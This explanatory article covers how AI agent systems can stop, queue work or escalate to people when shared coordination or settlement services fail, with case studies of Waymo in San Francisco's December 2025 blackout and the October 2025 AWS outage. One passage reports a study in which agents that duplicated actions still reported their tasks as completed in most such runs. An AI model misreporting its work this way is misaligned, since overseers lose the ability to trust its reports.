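# How AI agent systems should stop, keep working or call a person when shared infrastructure fails

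## What agents lose when their shared services fail

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through software tools or machines instead of only answering questions. Companies increasingly run agents in groups. Kimi's Agent Swarm puts up to a hundred on one job, according to *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on how such groups share resources. These groups depend on services that no single agent owns. A coordination layer assigns tasks to agents, stores the information they share and passes messages between them. A settlement layer makes payments and other transfers final. Either layer can fail while the agents keep running, so someone has to decide beforehand what the agents will do if that happens.

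Suppose two purchasing agents share a budget of $100,000, and a central ledger records what they have spent. Both lose contact with the ledger and with each other. Each last saw a balance of $100,000 and has a $60,000 order ready to send. If both send their orders, the company spends $120,000, which is $20,000 over budget. If either waits, that agent's work stops. One agent could safely send its order if the other were certain to wait, but they can't communicate to agree on which should wait.

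Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, uses nearly the same example, with orders of $45,000 and $60,000. Sterling calls the failure write skew, the database term for when two actions each respect a limit on their own but break it together. The proposed remedy is a central "meta-agent" that sees the whole budget and accepts or rejects every proposal. Because the meta-agent is itself a coordination layer, the problem returns if an outage prevents the agents from reaching it.

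Only part of an agent's work has this problem. *Position* (2026), which argues for better control of agents working at the same time, separates what belongs to an agent from what is shared according to who can alter it. An agent's reasoning and its context window (the text it is working from) are its own. Shared files and the mailboxes other agents write to belong to the common environment. A state change, then, is an action that alters a shared record or the outside world, such as sending an order or, less obviously, sending a message that another agent will act on. Comparing quotes and drafting the order are not state changes.

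### The CAP theorem

In 2000 the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that no web service can guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance at once. A partition is a break in the network that stops two groups of machines from exchanging messages. Gilbert and Lynch proved the conjecture in 2002 in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, and the result became known as the CAP theorem.

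In the CAP theorem, consistency, availability and partition tolerance have stricter meanings than in everyday use. Consistency means that all operations fit into a single order in which each appears to happen at one instant, as if one machine handled them one at a time. A read that begins after a write finishes must return the written value or a later one. Availability means that every request reaching a working machine eventually gets a response. Partition tolerance means that both guarantees hold even when the network loses any number of messages.

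The proof is by contradiction, using the budget as an example. Suppose A and B each keep a copy of the balance, and some program guarantees both consistency and availability. A records its purchase, which lowers the balance to $40,000. None of A's messages gets out, but availability requires A's copy to complete the write anyway. B then reads the balance from its own copy, which must also respond. B's copy has received exactly what it would have received if A had bought nothing, so it returns $100,000. But the read began after the write had finished, so consistency requires $40,000. The program therefore cannot provide both guarantees. A more capable model in B's place would not help, because it would read the same balance from the same copy.

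The theorem covers less than its reputation suggests. Kleppmann (2015), in *A Critique of the CAP Theorem*, points out that "available" here has little to do with uptime. The definition describes an algorithm, covers every working machine however isolated, and sets no limit on response time. A ledger that always answers within a week therefore counts as available. It stops counting if it refuses requests from even one cut-off agent, however good its uptime. Kleppmann also shows that the proof needs a partition that never ends. If every partition eventually heals, B's copy can satisfy the definition by waiting for the repair and then answering correctly. The theorem gives no guidance on how long to wait, which matters to a purchasing agent whose quote expires on Friday.

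The theorem also doesn't require every part of a system to make the same choice between consistency and availability. Gilbert and Lynch's *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* describes systems whose parts choose differently. It also explains that the theorem doesn't apply to services that need no coordination, such as one that returns the digits of pi. Drafting an order is closer to that kind of work. The theorem even allows both agents to spend during the outage if someone has split the budget between them in advance.

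### Slow, dead or already done

The agents can observe only that the ledger has not replied, although the example assumed they know they have lost it. In the basic model that Gilbert and Lynch use, with no clocks and no limit on delays, a machine cannot tell a lost message from a late one. The problem is therefore worse than the theorem alone suggests. A program that always answers cannot guarantee consistency even when the network loses no messages, because it will sometimes treat a slow network as a broken one.

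Clocks and known time limits change that. If a message takes at most *t*<sub>msg</sub> to arrive and the ledger takes at most *t*<sub>local</sub> to process it, then silence for longer than 2*t*<sub>msg</sub> + *t*<sub>local</sub> proves that a message got lost. With limits of two seconds and one second, the agent can be sure after five seconds. Few real networks guarantee such limits, so in practice the detection timeout (how long a service may be silent before agents treat it as down) is a guess. Agents may treat a slow ledger as down if the timeout is too short, or keep working from an old balance if it is too long.

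An agent that correctly concludes a service has failed may still not know whether its last request took effect. If the connection timed out just after the agent sent an order, the order may never have arrived, the supplier may have accepted it but the confirmation got lost, or it may still be waiting in a queue. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on such cases in simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, and checked the agents' actions against a hidden record of what had taken effect. When only the confirmation had been lost, the six frontier models almost always checked before retrying, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still on its way, the same check found nothing, so the models sent the request again, and 56% of runs ended in a duplicate. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending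 still duplicated the action, nearly all of them on services whose listings were slow to show recent changes. In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported its task as completed.

Li proves that no agent, however well designed, can both always finish the job when its request never arrived and always avoid duplicating a request that arrived late. If the delay is long enough, the two cases look identical until the agent resends. Until A learns more, it is prudent to count its $60,000 as spent and take no further action on the order.

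### Four responses to an outage

A degraded mode is a planned way of running with fewer permitted actions while something is broken. Most of these plans draw on four responses, and one agent can use all four at once for different parts of its work.

The purchasing agents can continue local work that they can undo, such as comparing quotes and drafting orders. If the ledger comes back with a balance too low for the purchase, the company has wasted some computing. The agents hold back outputs that others would act on, such as a delivery plan promising $60,000 of parts by Friday, because a production agent that reads it may book a factory line. They queue state changes, in this case the orders. A queued order is only a request, so when contact returns the ledger has to check each one against the current balance, accept one $60,000 order and refuse the other. The agents also call a person, who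 can phone the supplier, look at the bank account, or decide that an overspend costs less than an idle factory. An escalation limit sets when they must call, based on elapsed time, value at risk or number of waiting items.

Some evidence suggests that calling a person is worthwhile. Li found that when a simulated service offered no way to check whether an action had gone through, frontier agents turned to the human operator in 87% of runs and duplicated the action in 13%. When a check was available, agents trusted it, and they duplicated the action in 28 to 31% of runs on services without protection against repeats. However, Li's operator could see the true record and replied within 15 simulated minutes, which many companies could not match at night.

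*AgentCity* (2026), a design for agent economies that keep their official record on a blockchain, combines the four responses. When the blockchain stops taking entries, agents continue with tasks that do not depend on an unconfirmed step. The system holds their results in a buffer and delivers nothing to the customer. It also queues changes to the record in their original order and notifies human adjudicators. A default threshold of 30 minutes limits how much unconfirmed work can pile up before a person has to review it. If nobody then authorises the work to continue, a second timer aborts it.

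That abort resembles an emergency stop, which is a command or automatic trigger after which no further state change should take effect. The four responses instead keep a job alive so that it can resume later. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), a draft architecture for agent systems, makes the same distinction. Escalation pauses the work and opens a review task for an accountable person, while termination stops the work, contains its side effects and preserves the evidence. An emergency stop also has to cover queued requests, or A's order will go out at the next reconnection, after everyone believes A has stopped. It has to account for requests already in flight too, and in practice a stop command may not stop everything.

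However the agents respond, they should end up in a safe state, which is the condition a system should reach when it can no longer work normally. The purchasing agents are in a safe state when they have stopped sending orders, saved their drafts, and listed every order whose outcome is unknown. For a robot holding a load above someone's head, simply stopping could be the worst option.

### Failing closed and failing open

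Many agents must ask a checking service for permission before they act. An agent that cannot reach this service can refuse the action (fail closed) or allow it (fail open). A $60,000 payment should fail closed, since a delay usually does little harm and money is hard to get back. A robot arm that is pressing on someone's hand should be able to let go without a server's permission. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a permission gate for robots controlled by language models. The gate refuses ordinary actions when its checks fail, but a separate, narrow policy authorises a few actions in advance. These are stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a human for help. Choosing how each action should fail seems sounder than choosing one setting for the whole agent.

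*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) calls failing closed the only acceptable default where regulation requires the checks. But this can block all tool use. The gateway described in *Governed MCP* (2026) passes every tool call through a checking model, and it denies every call on the system while that model is unavailable. The robot framework in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) also fails closed, and the paper acknowledges that this may itself cause failures in time-critical work.

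Default settings are worth checking before an outage. In *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), the documentation of an agent policy service recommends failing closed for every role that enforces rules, but the service fails open by default. The software writes a marker to disk noting that nothing checked the call, then runs it. If a company left this setting alone, its purchasing agents would keep spending during an outage. Sharma and Shah forbid treating an unreachable control service as permission to bypass control.

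*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) deliberately takes the opposite approach. Its inventory agent keeps serving orders from a local copy when it loses the central database, within the limits of a caution policy. When the connection returns, the system merges the entries in order, and the central source settles ties. This is reasonable for a shop selling cheap goods, because if it promises the same item twice, it can refund one customer and apologize. With the shared budget, the merge would reveal the $20,000 overspend only after both suppliers had received their orders.

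### Leases, heartbeats and idempotency keys

A lease is a permission that expires unless its holder renews it in time. Suppose the ledger gives agent A the sole right to spend for ten minutes. If the connection breaks in the third minute, A may continue until the tenth and must then stop, and the ledger can give the right to B without contacting A. Revoking an ordinary permission would require a message to A, which the outage would block. Leases require clocks that run at about the same speed, and a margin for orders that A sends in the last seconds but that arrive after the lease has ended. Sharma and Shah want lease, capability and risk class to limit all offline work, with short-lived grants and a live check for high-risk actions. A cut-off agent could then act on outdated authority for no longer than the length of its lease.

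A heartbeat is a regular signal whose absence counts as a sign of failure. If the ledger sends one every ten seconds and the agents treat three misses as an outage, the detection timeout is about thirty seconds. Missed heartbeats may mean that the ledger has crashed or only that the network is congested. Receiving heartbeats doesn't prove that the ledger works either, since it can keep sending them while the database behind it rejects every write. Agents also send heartbeats to the coordination layer, where a wrong inference can do more damage. If the layer marks agent A as failed and reassigns its order to agent B while A is still running behind a broken link, the company buys the same parts twice. Making the layer wait until A's lease expires before it reassigns the order removes most of that risk.

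An idempotency key is a unique label on a request that lets the receiver carry it out only once, even if it arrives several times. If agent A sends an order with a key and gets no reply, it sends the order again with the same key, and the supplier's system recognises the key and returns the first result. The tools in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) keep a key for 24 hours by default, which is long enough for retries after a timeout but too short for orders queued over a long weekend. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time slot. The agent has to store that key with the queued order, because recomputing it in a later time slot would produce a different key.

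Idempotency keys work well when agents reuse the original key for each retry. Once every service in Li's simulation accepted keys, agents attached them in 98% of runs with faults, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key while the first request was still in flight produced a duplicate, but both retries with a new key did. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) treats a retry as justified if the original key protects it, or if there is proof that the first attempt has ended without effect and cannot take effect later. In its tests, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labelled a second, invalid key "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". The related models Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. It is probably wiser to let the software around the model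 keep the key than to trust the model with it.

None of this keeps the agents within their shared budget, because A's order and B's order are different requests with different keys. Each goes through exactly once, and the total is still $120,000.

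## Waymo robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

An agent that calls a person for help needs someone free to answer. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a failure on the utility PG&E's network cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Driverless taxis from Waymo, the leading robotaxi company in the United States, sent requests for help to the same small staff from across the affected area.

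Waymo's robotaxis are AI agents that act through machines, and on the evening of the blackout they depended on two shared services, the traffic signals and Waymo's remote staff. Traffic signals determine who crosses first, much as a coordination layer determines which agent takes a task. Many signals went dark, but the cars had a fallback that mostly worked. The remote staff kept working throughout but fell behind, and some cars stood at intersections until the staff caught up.

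### How a car crosses a dark signal

Most of the public evidence comes from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxis to carry passengers. In the first, dated 30 January, Waymo (2026) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where every car stops and then crosses in order of arrival. Drivers work out that order by watching one another, so the rule works without electricity or a central service.

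In some cases the car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can safely go and waits until the answer comes, so the check fails closed. The assistants do not drive the car. According to Waymo's blog post *Advice, not control* (2026), they respond to specific requests, do not watch any car continuously, and give advice that the car may reject. A message typically takes about 150 milliseconds one way to an American centre and 250 to one abroad, so a car that waits for minutes is almost certainly waiting for a person rather than the network.

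Waymo introduced these confirmations out of caution during its early deployment, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published within days of the blackout. They had worked in smaller outages. One dark signal on an ordinary day produces a handful of requests, which any idle assistant can answer. In a blackout, many cars send requests at about the same time. The number of requests grows with the size of the fleet and the number of dark signals, but the number of assistants on shift stays the same.

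### From noon to the suspension

Waymo detected the first dark traffic signals at about noon. It says its cars had no notable trouble with them for the next few hours. At about 3 pm it began to call cars back to the depot because the power had also failed at its own facilities. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above usual and answers slowed down. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion on streets that were already disorderly. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its ride service and hurried to park its cars or bring them in. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out. Waymo does not explain why the surge in requests came five hours after the first dark signals.

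Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent at least some time driving in the affected area. They had 1,593 stoppage events, or about two per car. The CPUC defines a stoppage event as a stop of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these events, the car then drove on by itself. Waymo retrieved the remaining cars manually, including some that had parked out of the way.

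Waymo warns that the 1,593 is not a count of cars stuck at dark signals, since some had stopped because of traffic, a difficult merge or another driver's erratic behaviour. It adds that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed help. Both cautions seem fair, but the 96% figure also needs a caveat, because it describes how the stops ended and not how long they lasted. It would include a car that blocked a lane for half an hour before driving away as well as one that paused for two minutes and five seconds.

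Waymo reports how long the stops lasted to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), but treats those reports as confidential. At a hearing on 9 January, it also claimed confidentiality for the number of stops, but later decided to publish that figure. When the commission asked whether there were passengers in the stopped cars, Waymo replied with its general advice that riders should stay seated and belted but may get out if they think that is better.

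### What the city recorded

The agency wrote the second filing, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (13 February 2026), with the city's fire, police and emergency departments. It counted 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The agency counted several calls about one event as one incident and left out complaints that named no place. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one car, and a fifth mentioned emergency services.

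The city's figure of 42 is compatible with the 1,593 stops that the cars logged. The cars logged their stops automatically, but the city learned of one only if somebody called 311 or 911, or if a transit operator or fire official reported it, so SFMTA believes that its figures are much too low. The comparison with the week before is also imperfect, because a blackout would have caused more traffic problems, and perhaps more calls, whatever Waymo's cars did. SFMTA concedes that it cannot cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage.

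In one case, the city dispatched an ambulance at 5:14 pm to a location near Natoma and 7th Streets, and a disabled Waymo blocked it on the way. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and asked for someone to move the car. They called again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late.

Firefighters set out for a building fire off Grant Avenue at 5:32. That same minute, the city messaged robotaxi companies to avoid the area, and it messaged them again at 5:37. A Waymo blocked Grant Avenue completely and delayed one of the units. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold at 5:53.

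An earlier case fits less well with Waymo's timeline. At 2:20 pm, firefighters arriving at the substation that had caused the outage found a Waymo blocking traffic, and they had to move it before more units could get in. This was well before the surge in requests, during the hours when Waymo says its cars were handling dark traffic signals. Perhaps the car had stopped for some other reason. Even so, Waymo could have learned from the blocked road early in the afternoon that its cars needed attention.

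Between roughly 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold by the city's estimate. One call lasted 53 minutes. This happened on a day when the city's 911 operators took 3,978 calls, compared with an average of 2,785. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly. In a similar incident on 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls lasting 38 minutes in all, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

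First responders sometimes gave up on getting help by phone and moved the cars themselves. The city documented at least four such incidents, while Waymo knows of two. Responders can move the cars only because Waymo's vehicles still have controls for a human driver. In its opening comments, SFMTA warned that vehicles that police and firefighters cannot move without a tow truck could cause much more harm in a large failure.

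The busiest period for reports was 6 to 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. Some of the delay may be because people tend to call about a car after it has blocked the road for a while. But suspending rides also does little for a car already stopped in an intersection. The car still needs an answer or a clear place to park, and it may have to cross more dark signals to reach a depot. Waymo directed its cars to pull over and then brought them back in waves. The safe state for a robotaxi is to be parked out of traffic, and getting hundreds of cars parked took much longer than suspending the service.

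Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless car safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. He said programmers often make such cars stop and request help in uncertain situations, and here too many sent requests at once. That seems right, although the cars are designed to wait in the road until they get an answer, and no manager could have changed that at 5 pm.

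### How many assistants would have been enough?

Waymo's filing does not give the number of requests the cars sent, how long an answer took, or how many assistants were on duty. All seven companies that US Senator Edward J. Markey questioned in February 2026 refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The following calculation is therefore an illustration, in which only the number of cars and the size of the staff come from Waymo.

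Suppose that all 829 cars are in the area at once, that each asks for confirmation every 10 minutes, and that an assistant needs 30 seconds per answer. The cars then send 82.9 requests a minute, and each one occupies somebody for half a minute. On average the number of busy assistants is

829 × 0.5 ÷ 10 ≈ 41.

If the blackout spreads and each car sends a request every 5 minutes, the same calculation gives 83. These are minimums, because requests arrive in bunches and a staff with no spare capacity would fall behind.

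As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The number may have been different during the blackout two months earlier. These assistants serve every city and include the Event Response Team, whose members also deal with crashes and emergency services. Only that team can move a stopped vehicle, Waymo said in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Assistants in the two Philippine centres could confirm a crossing but could not move a car blocking an ambulance.

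The worldwide shift could supply the 41 assistants if more than half of its staff worked on San Francisco, but the whole shift has fewer than 83. If the assistants divided their time among cities in proportion to the number of cars in each, San Francisco would get the equivalent of about 19 assistants.

When there are too few assistants, one feature of Waymo's design limits the damage: a waiting car sends no new requests. The resulting delay is easy to work out. A group of *c* assistants who are always busy, and who need *s* minutes per answer, give *c*/*s* answers a minute. If *N* cars share these equally, each gets an answer every *Ns*/*c* minutes. If a car would otherwise ask every *T* minutes, the difference is time spent waiting in the queue:

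*W* = *Ns*/*c* − *T*.

If the result is negative, the staff can keep up and no lasting queue forms. The waits below are for 829 cars and 30 seconds per answer.

| Assistants free for San Francisco | Wait if each car asks every 10 minutes | Wait if each car asks every 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 70 (the whole worldwide shift) | no lasting queue | 0.9 minutes |
| 35 (half of it) | 1.8 minutes | 6.8 minutes |
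| 19 (a share in proportion to the cars) | 11.8 minutes | 16.8 minutes |

The waits level off instead of growing all evening only because so many cars have stopped. With 35 assistants and a request from each moving car every 5 minutes, about 514 of the 829 cars would be standing still at any moment. If software agents repeated unanswered requests every minute, their waits would not level off in this way, because the queue would fill with copies. San Francisco's dispatchers made similar duplicate requests when they called the hotline again about a car they had already reported.

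The assumed request rates are probably high. Waymo says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, an average of eight or nine for each of the 829 cars, and only some of the crossings led to a request. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, they would have kept about five assistants busy if spread evenly over eleven hours, or about 58 if they had all fallen within one hour.

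On these figures, a full shift of 70 assistants could have kept up with requests, but the actual staff fell far enough behind to leave cars stopped. Either few assistants were available for San Francisco, or requests from jammed intersections took much longer than half a minute to answer, or the cars sent many requests for other reasons. Waymo could settle this by publishing the missing figures on staffing, answer times and requests. Those figures would also show which change would help most, since halving the time per answer shortens the queue as much as doubling the staff.

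### What Waymo changed

Waymo reported two fixes. The first is an internal alert triggered by a sudden increase in requests about dark signals. It works like an escalation limit on the number of waiting items, and it should let Waymo act faster than it did in the blackout, when 55 minutes passed between the surge and the suspension. How much faster depends on the level that triggers the alert and on what staff may then do without further approval, neither of which Waymo has described.

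The second fix lets Waymo mark a region as blacked out. Cars in that region can then link a dark signal to the outage, so they request help less often and, in Waymo's words, can navigate "more decisively". This lengthens *T* in the calculation above. If each car requested help every 30 minutes instead of every 5, the number of busy assistants would fall from 83 to 14.

This change moves some risk back to the car. The confirmation presumably guarded against mistaking a working signal for a dead one because of, say, glare or a single broken lamp. A car that makes this mistake may drive out in front of traffic that has a green light. When the district has lost power, a car that judges a signal to be dead will usually be right, but it could be wrong about signals in the marked region that still work or have just regained power. Police officers may also be directing traffic by hand, as they were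 on 20 December, and the car then has to understand their gestures with less help. A wrong or outdated outage mark would mislead every car in the region at once.

Human confirmation is an imperfect safeguard, though. According to Markey's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Waymo has not said how often assistants answered "no" at dark signals, or how often they were right. These figures matter most here, because if assistants almost never answered "no", the checks took up a great deal of road space and added little safety.

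As Waymo describes them, neither fix changes what a car does when it asks a remote assistant for help and the answer comes late. One alternative is for the car to wait a set time and then pull over without permission. Markey's office, citing Waymo's letter, reports that companies often design their cars to do this when the cars cannot reach an assistant in time. The office objects that a car may be unable to get off the road without advice, which is a real difficulty in a jammed intersection. Still, pulling over early, while there is space, would keep some cars out of the way. Companies would have to choose a waiting time that balances blocked lanes against needless stops.

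Half a year after the blackout, dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a large park by the Golden Gate Bridge, after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of charge and had to be towed. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that the idling cars blocked traffic for hours.

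Marking a blacked-out region would not have helped that night, because traffic caused the trouble. The incident also shows that a robotaxi cannot wait indefinitely. Its battery drains while it stands, and once the battery is empty, the car cannot move, however quickly a person instructs it to. Waymo was operating in 15 American cities by August, and its cars kept encountering situations for which they had no scripted response, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

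### Whether robotaxis need new emergency rules

Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address in its current rule-making. It said its cars had handled the vast majority of dark signals, it had already made improvements, and it has incident managers on duty around the clock and more than 100 specialists on call. It also opposed any required response time for customer support, which serves the passengers. Waymo argued that a fixed standard would be a hindrance because staffing needs change as fleets grow and cars need less help. It preferred that each company state its expected response times in a safety plan.

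San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that suit the size of each fleet. Companies would have to consult the city on these plans, test them in joint exercises, update them as they expand, and report the number, duration and location of stops when a local authority asks. The city is looking ahead to larger fleets and worse disasters. An earthquake could start fires, break roads and force evacuations, and a few hundred stationary cars would matter far more than they did in the blackout.

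The city has the better argument on this point. Waymo called the blackout a novel challenge, but it was already familiar with dark signals and with cars requesting confirmation. Only the number of simultaneous requests was new, and Waymo could have predicted that with an exercise or even a rough calculation. Its two fixes address the cause it has now seen. A written plan would not by itself shorten a queue of requests, and the city's demand for data on stops may be the most useful part of its list.

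California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses the vehicles, has adopted rules that address some of the city's complaints. It explained its reasons in its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), eight months before the blackout, and finalised the rules on 28 April 2026. From 1 July 2026, the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to certify that staff who know the vehicle's situation answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds. Those staff must be able to immobilise the car, have it move as an emergency official directs, or let the official move it. When officials send an electronic message closing off an area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The DMV may also restrict a company's permit, for example by cutting the number of cars it runs in an area.

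A dispatcher should therefore no longer have to spend 53 minutes on the phone. But the 30-second limit applies to emergency officials, and the rule doesn't limit how long a car may wait for an assistant. The two-minute limit applies to sending the instruction, so a car stuck at a dark signal could receive it promptly and still not move. Companies must also describe what the car can do if its communication link fails or degrades. On 20 December the problem was that too few people were available, and a company could plausibly leave that situation out of its description.

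The legal blog Inside Global Tech notes that the DMV's rules do not alter the California Public Utilities Commission's (CPUC) separate requirements for robotaxis. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which one commissioner proposed in September, covers exemptions, the reinstatement of permits, operating areas, airports and vehicles without human controls, but not emergency planning. It has no legal effect unless the commission votes for it, and 8 October was the earliest date for a vote. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance.

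The state legislature has passed SB 1246 and sent it to the governor, according to the Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. The bill would set state standards for remote staff and for local technicians who attend incidents. Conklin (2026), who supports the bill on behalf of an association of Californian cities, writes in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that existing law does not require companies to send anyone to the scene when their cars crash or block a road.

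An earlier version, which the California Legislature analysed, would have required at least one remote assistant or driver for every three robotaxis. For Waymo's whole fleet in February 2026, that would mean 1,000 people on duty instead of about 70. If each answer took 30 seconds, they could keep up even if every car requested help every 90 seconds, a far higher rate than any in the table above. On an ordinary day, most of them would have little to do. It would probably be cheaper to limit how long a car may stand in a traffic lane without an answer. Each company could meet that limit with more staff, fewer requests, or cars that pull over in time.

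## Amazon's cloud outage of October 2025 and its guidance for agent systems

In the San Francisco blackout, a small staff fell behind because hundreds of cars requested help at about the same time. Software can overload other software in the same way. In October 2025, a central database in Amazon's cloud was unreachable for less than three hours. When it returned, the machines that depended on it all tried to reconnect, and the system that managed them stopped making progress. Amazon's server rental service took more than eleven additional hours to recover.

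Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents computing power and storage to other companies. The failure began in its Northern Virginia region, a group of data centres, with DynamoDB, a database that customers and many of Amazon's own services use. The messaging app Signal stopped working, and Slack and Zoom had problems, according to Gergely's *What caused the large AWS outage?*. In an agent system, a database like this might hold the task list or the spending ledger, so the agents would lose their coordination layer if it failed. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) gives the sequence of events in Pacific time, starting late on Sunday 19 October.

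### How DynamoDB lost its address

Programs find Amazon's DynamoDB database through DNS, which translates names into numerical addresses. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region to spread requests over many servers, so Amazon updates their addresses automatically. A program called the Planner writes plans listing which load balancers should receive traffic, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply these plans. Each copy runs in a separate set of data centres so that updates continue if one set fails.

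An Enactor checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one in force. That night one Enactor fell far behind. Craig Howard, who works on DynamoDB, explained why in a conference talk that Kazuya published as a transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The Enactors use a lock so that only one of them changes a record at a time, and the slow one had failed to get the lock several times in a row. Its plan was very old by the time it succeeded, but it had passed its check long before. Three things then happened in quick succession:

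1. A second Enactor finished applying the newest plan and began to delete very old ones.
2. The slow Enactor put its old plan into force, overwriting the newer plan.
3. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and every address for DynamoDB in the region disappeared with it.

The next plan should have quickly repaired the damage. But every update also saved a pointer to the previous plan, so that an operator could undo the change. The previous plan no longer existed, and the software couldn't handle a pointer to a missing plan. The update and the pointer had to succeed together, so every later update failed.

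A purchasing agent makes the slow Enactor's mistake if it reads a balance, waits in a queue and then spends the money without checking the balance again. Comparing the plans' ages at the moment of writing would probably have prevented the outage. Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that the spare Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the undo pointer were all meant to improve reliability. Careful design at the start would not have been enough, because when Amazon later built a mathematical model of the system, it found that the original design did not have the race and that small changes over the years had introduced it.

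Engineers traced the fault to DNS at 12:38 am, 50 minutes after it began. The responsible team alone had received hundreds of alarms. One pointed to the cause, but the team took 15 minutes to find it. The plans had long random identifiers instead of readable names, which slowed tired people down. Many repair tools also needed a working Enactor, so the engineers had to fix some of the tools first. They restored the addresses at 2:25 am. Some customers could not connect until 2:40 because their systems kept using the empty answer they had stored.

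### Why recovery took so much longer than the first fault

EC2, Amazon's server rental service, manages its physical machines with leases. A program called the DropletWorkflow Manager checks each machine every few minutes and renews its lease. These checks need DynamoDB, so leases began to lapse after 11:48 pm. A machine without a lease could not take on new rented servers or make changes such as a reboot, but the servers already running on it kept working normally.

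When DynamoDB returned, the manager tried to renew leases across the whole region. The region had so many machines that attempts timed out before the manager could complete them, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse".

Amazon has not published the numbers, but a simplified example shows how a busy system can achieve nothing. Suppose 100,000 machines need leases, the manager can complete 200 renewals a second, and an attempt fails if it takes more than 300 seconds. If the manager works on all of them at once and divides its effort equally, each renewal takes

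100,000 ÷ 200 = 500 seconds.

Every attempt therefore fails at 300 seconds, and all 100,000 start again. If the manager admits 40,000 at a time, each full batch takes 200 seconds, and every machine has a lease after 500 seconds. If a manager completes *r* renewals a second and each has a time limit of *T* seconds, accepting more than *rT* at once, which is 60,000 here, reduces the number that finish.

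At 4:14 am the engineers limited incoming requests and began restarting the managers, which cleared the queues of old attempts. All machines had leases again by 5:28, 74 minutes later. Before the restarts, the engineers had spent 109 minutes trying other remedies because Amazon had no established procedure for this failure.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | DynamoDB's address record becomes empty |
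| 12:38 am | Engineers trace the fault to DNS |
| 2:25 am | Engineers restore the record, and lease renewals pile up |
| 4:14 am | Engineers limit requests and begin restarting the lease managers |
| 5:28 am | All machines have leases, but a backlog of network settings remains |
| 9:36 am | Engineers switch off automatic failover for load balancers |
| 10:36 am | New servers receive their network settings at normal speed |
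| 11:23 am | Engineers begin to relax the limits on requests |
| 1:50 pm | EC2 works normally |
| 2:09 pm | Engineers switch automatic failover back on |

Brooker (2019), an engineer at AWS, had described this type of failure six years earlier. Many systems have two stable states, one normal and one overloaded, so removing the original cause does not return an overloaded system to normal. One remedy is to have the system do the same amount of coordination work however much is needed. Much of that work is wasted on an ordinary day, but the coordination load never rises above what the system already handles.

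A coordination layer that gives leases to agents has the same weakness. If an outage lasts longer than the leases, every agent needs a new one when the layer returns. Each agent can wait a random time before requesting one, and the layer can admit them in batches. Amazon's engineers also held back background jobs in Lambda, a service that runs small programs on demand, so that requests with somebody waiting could go through first. Purchasing agents could similarly send the order that keeps a factory running before they refresh last month's quotes.

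### Automatic reactions that made matters worse

After 5:28 am, new servers could start, but many had no working network connection because the separate system that sends them their network settings was still working through hours of delayed changes. The load balancers' health checks, which serve as heartbeats, began testing these servers too early. The checks failed even when the servers were healthy, so the load balancers took them out of service, then put them back when the next check passed.

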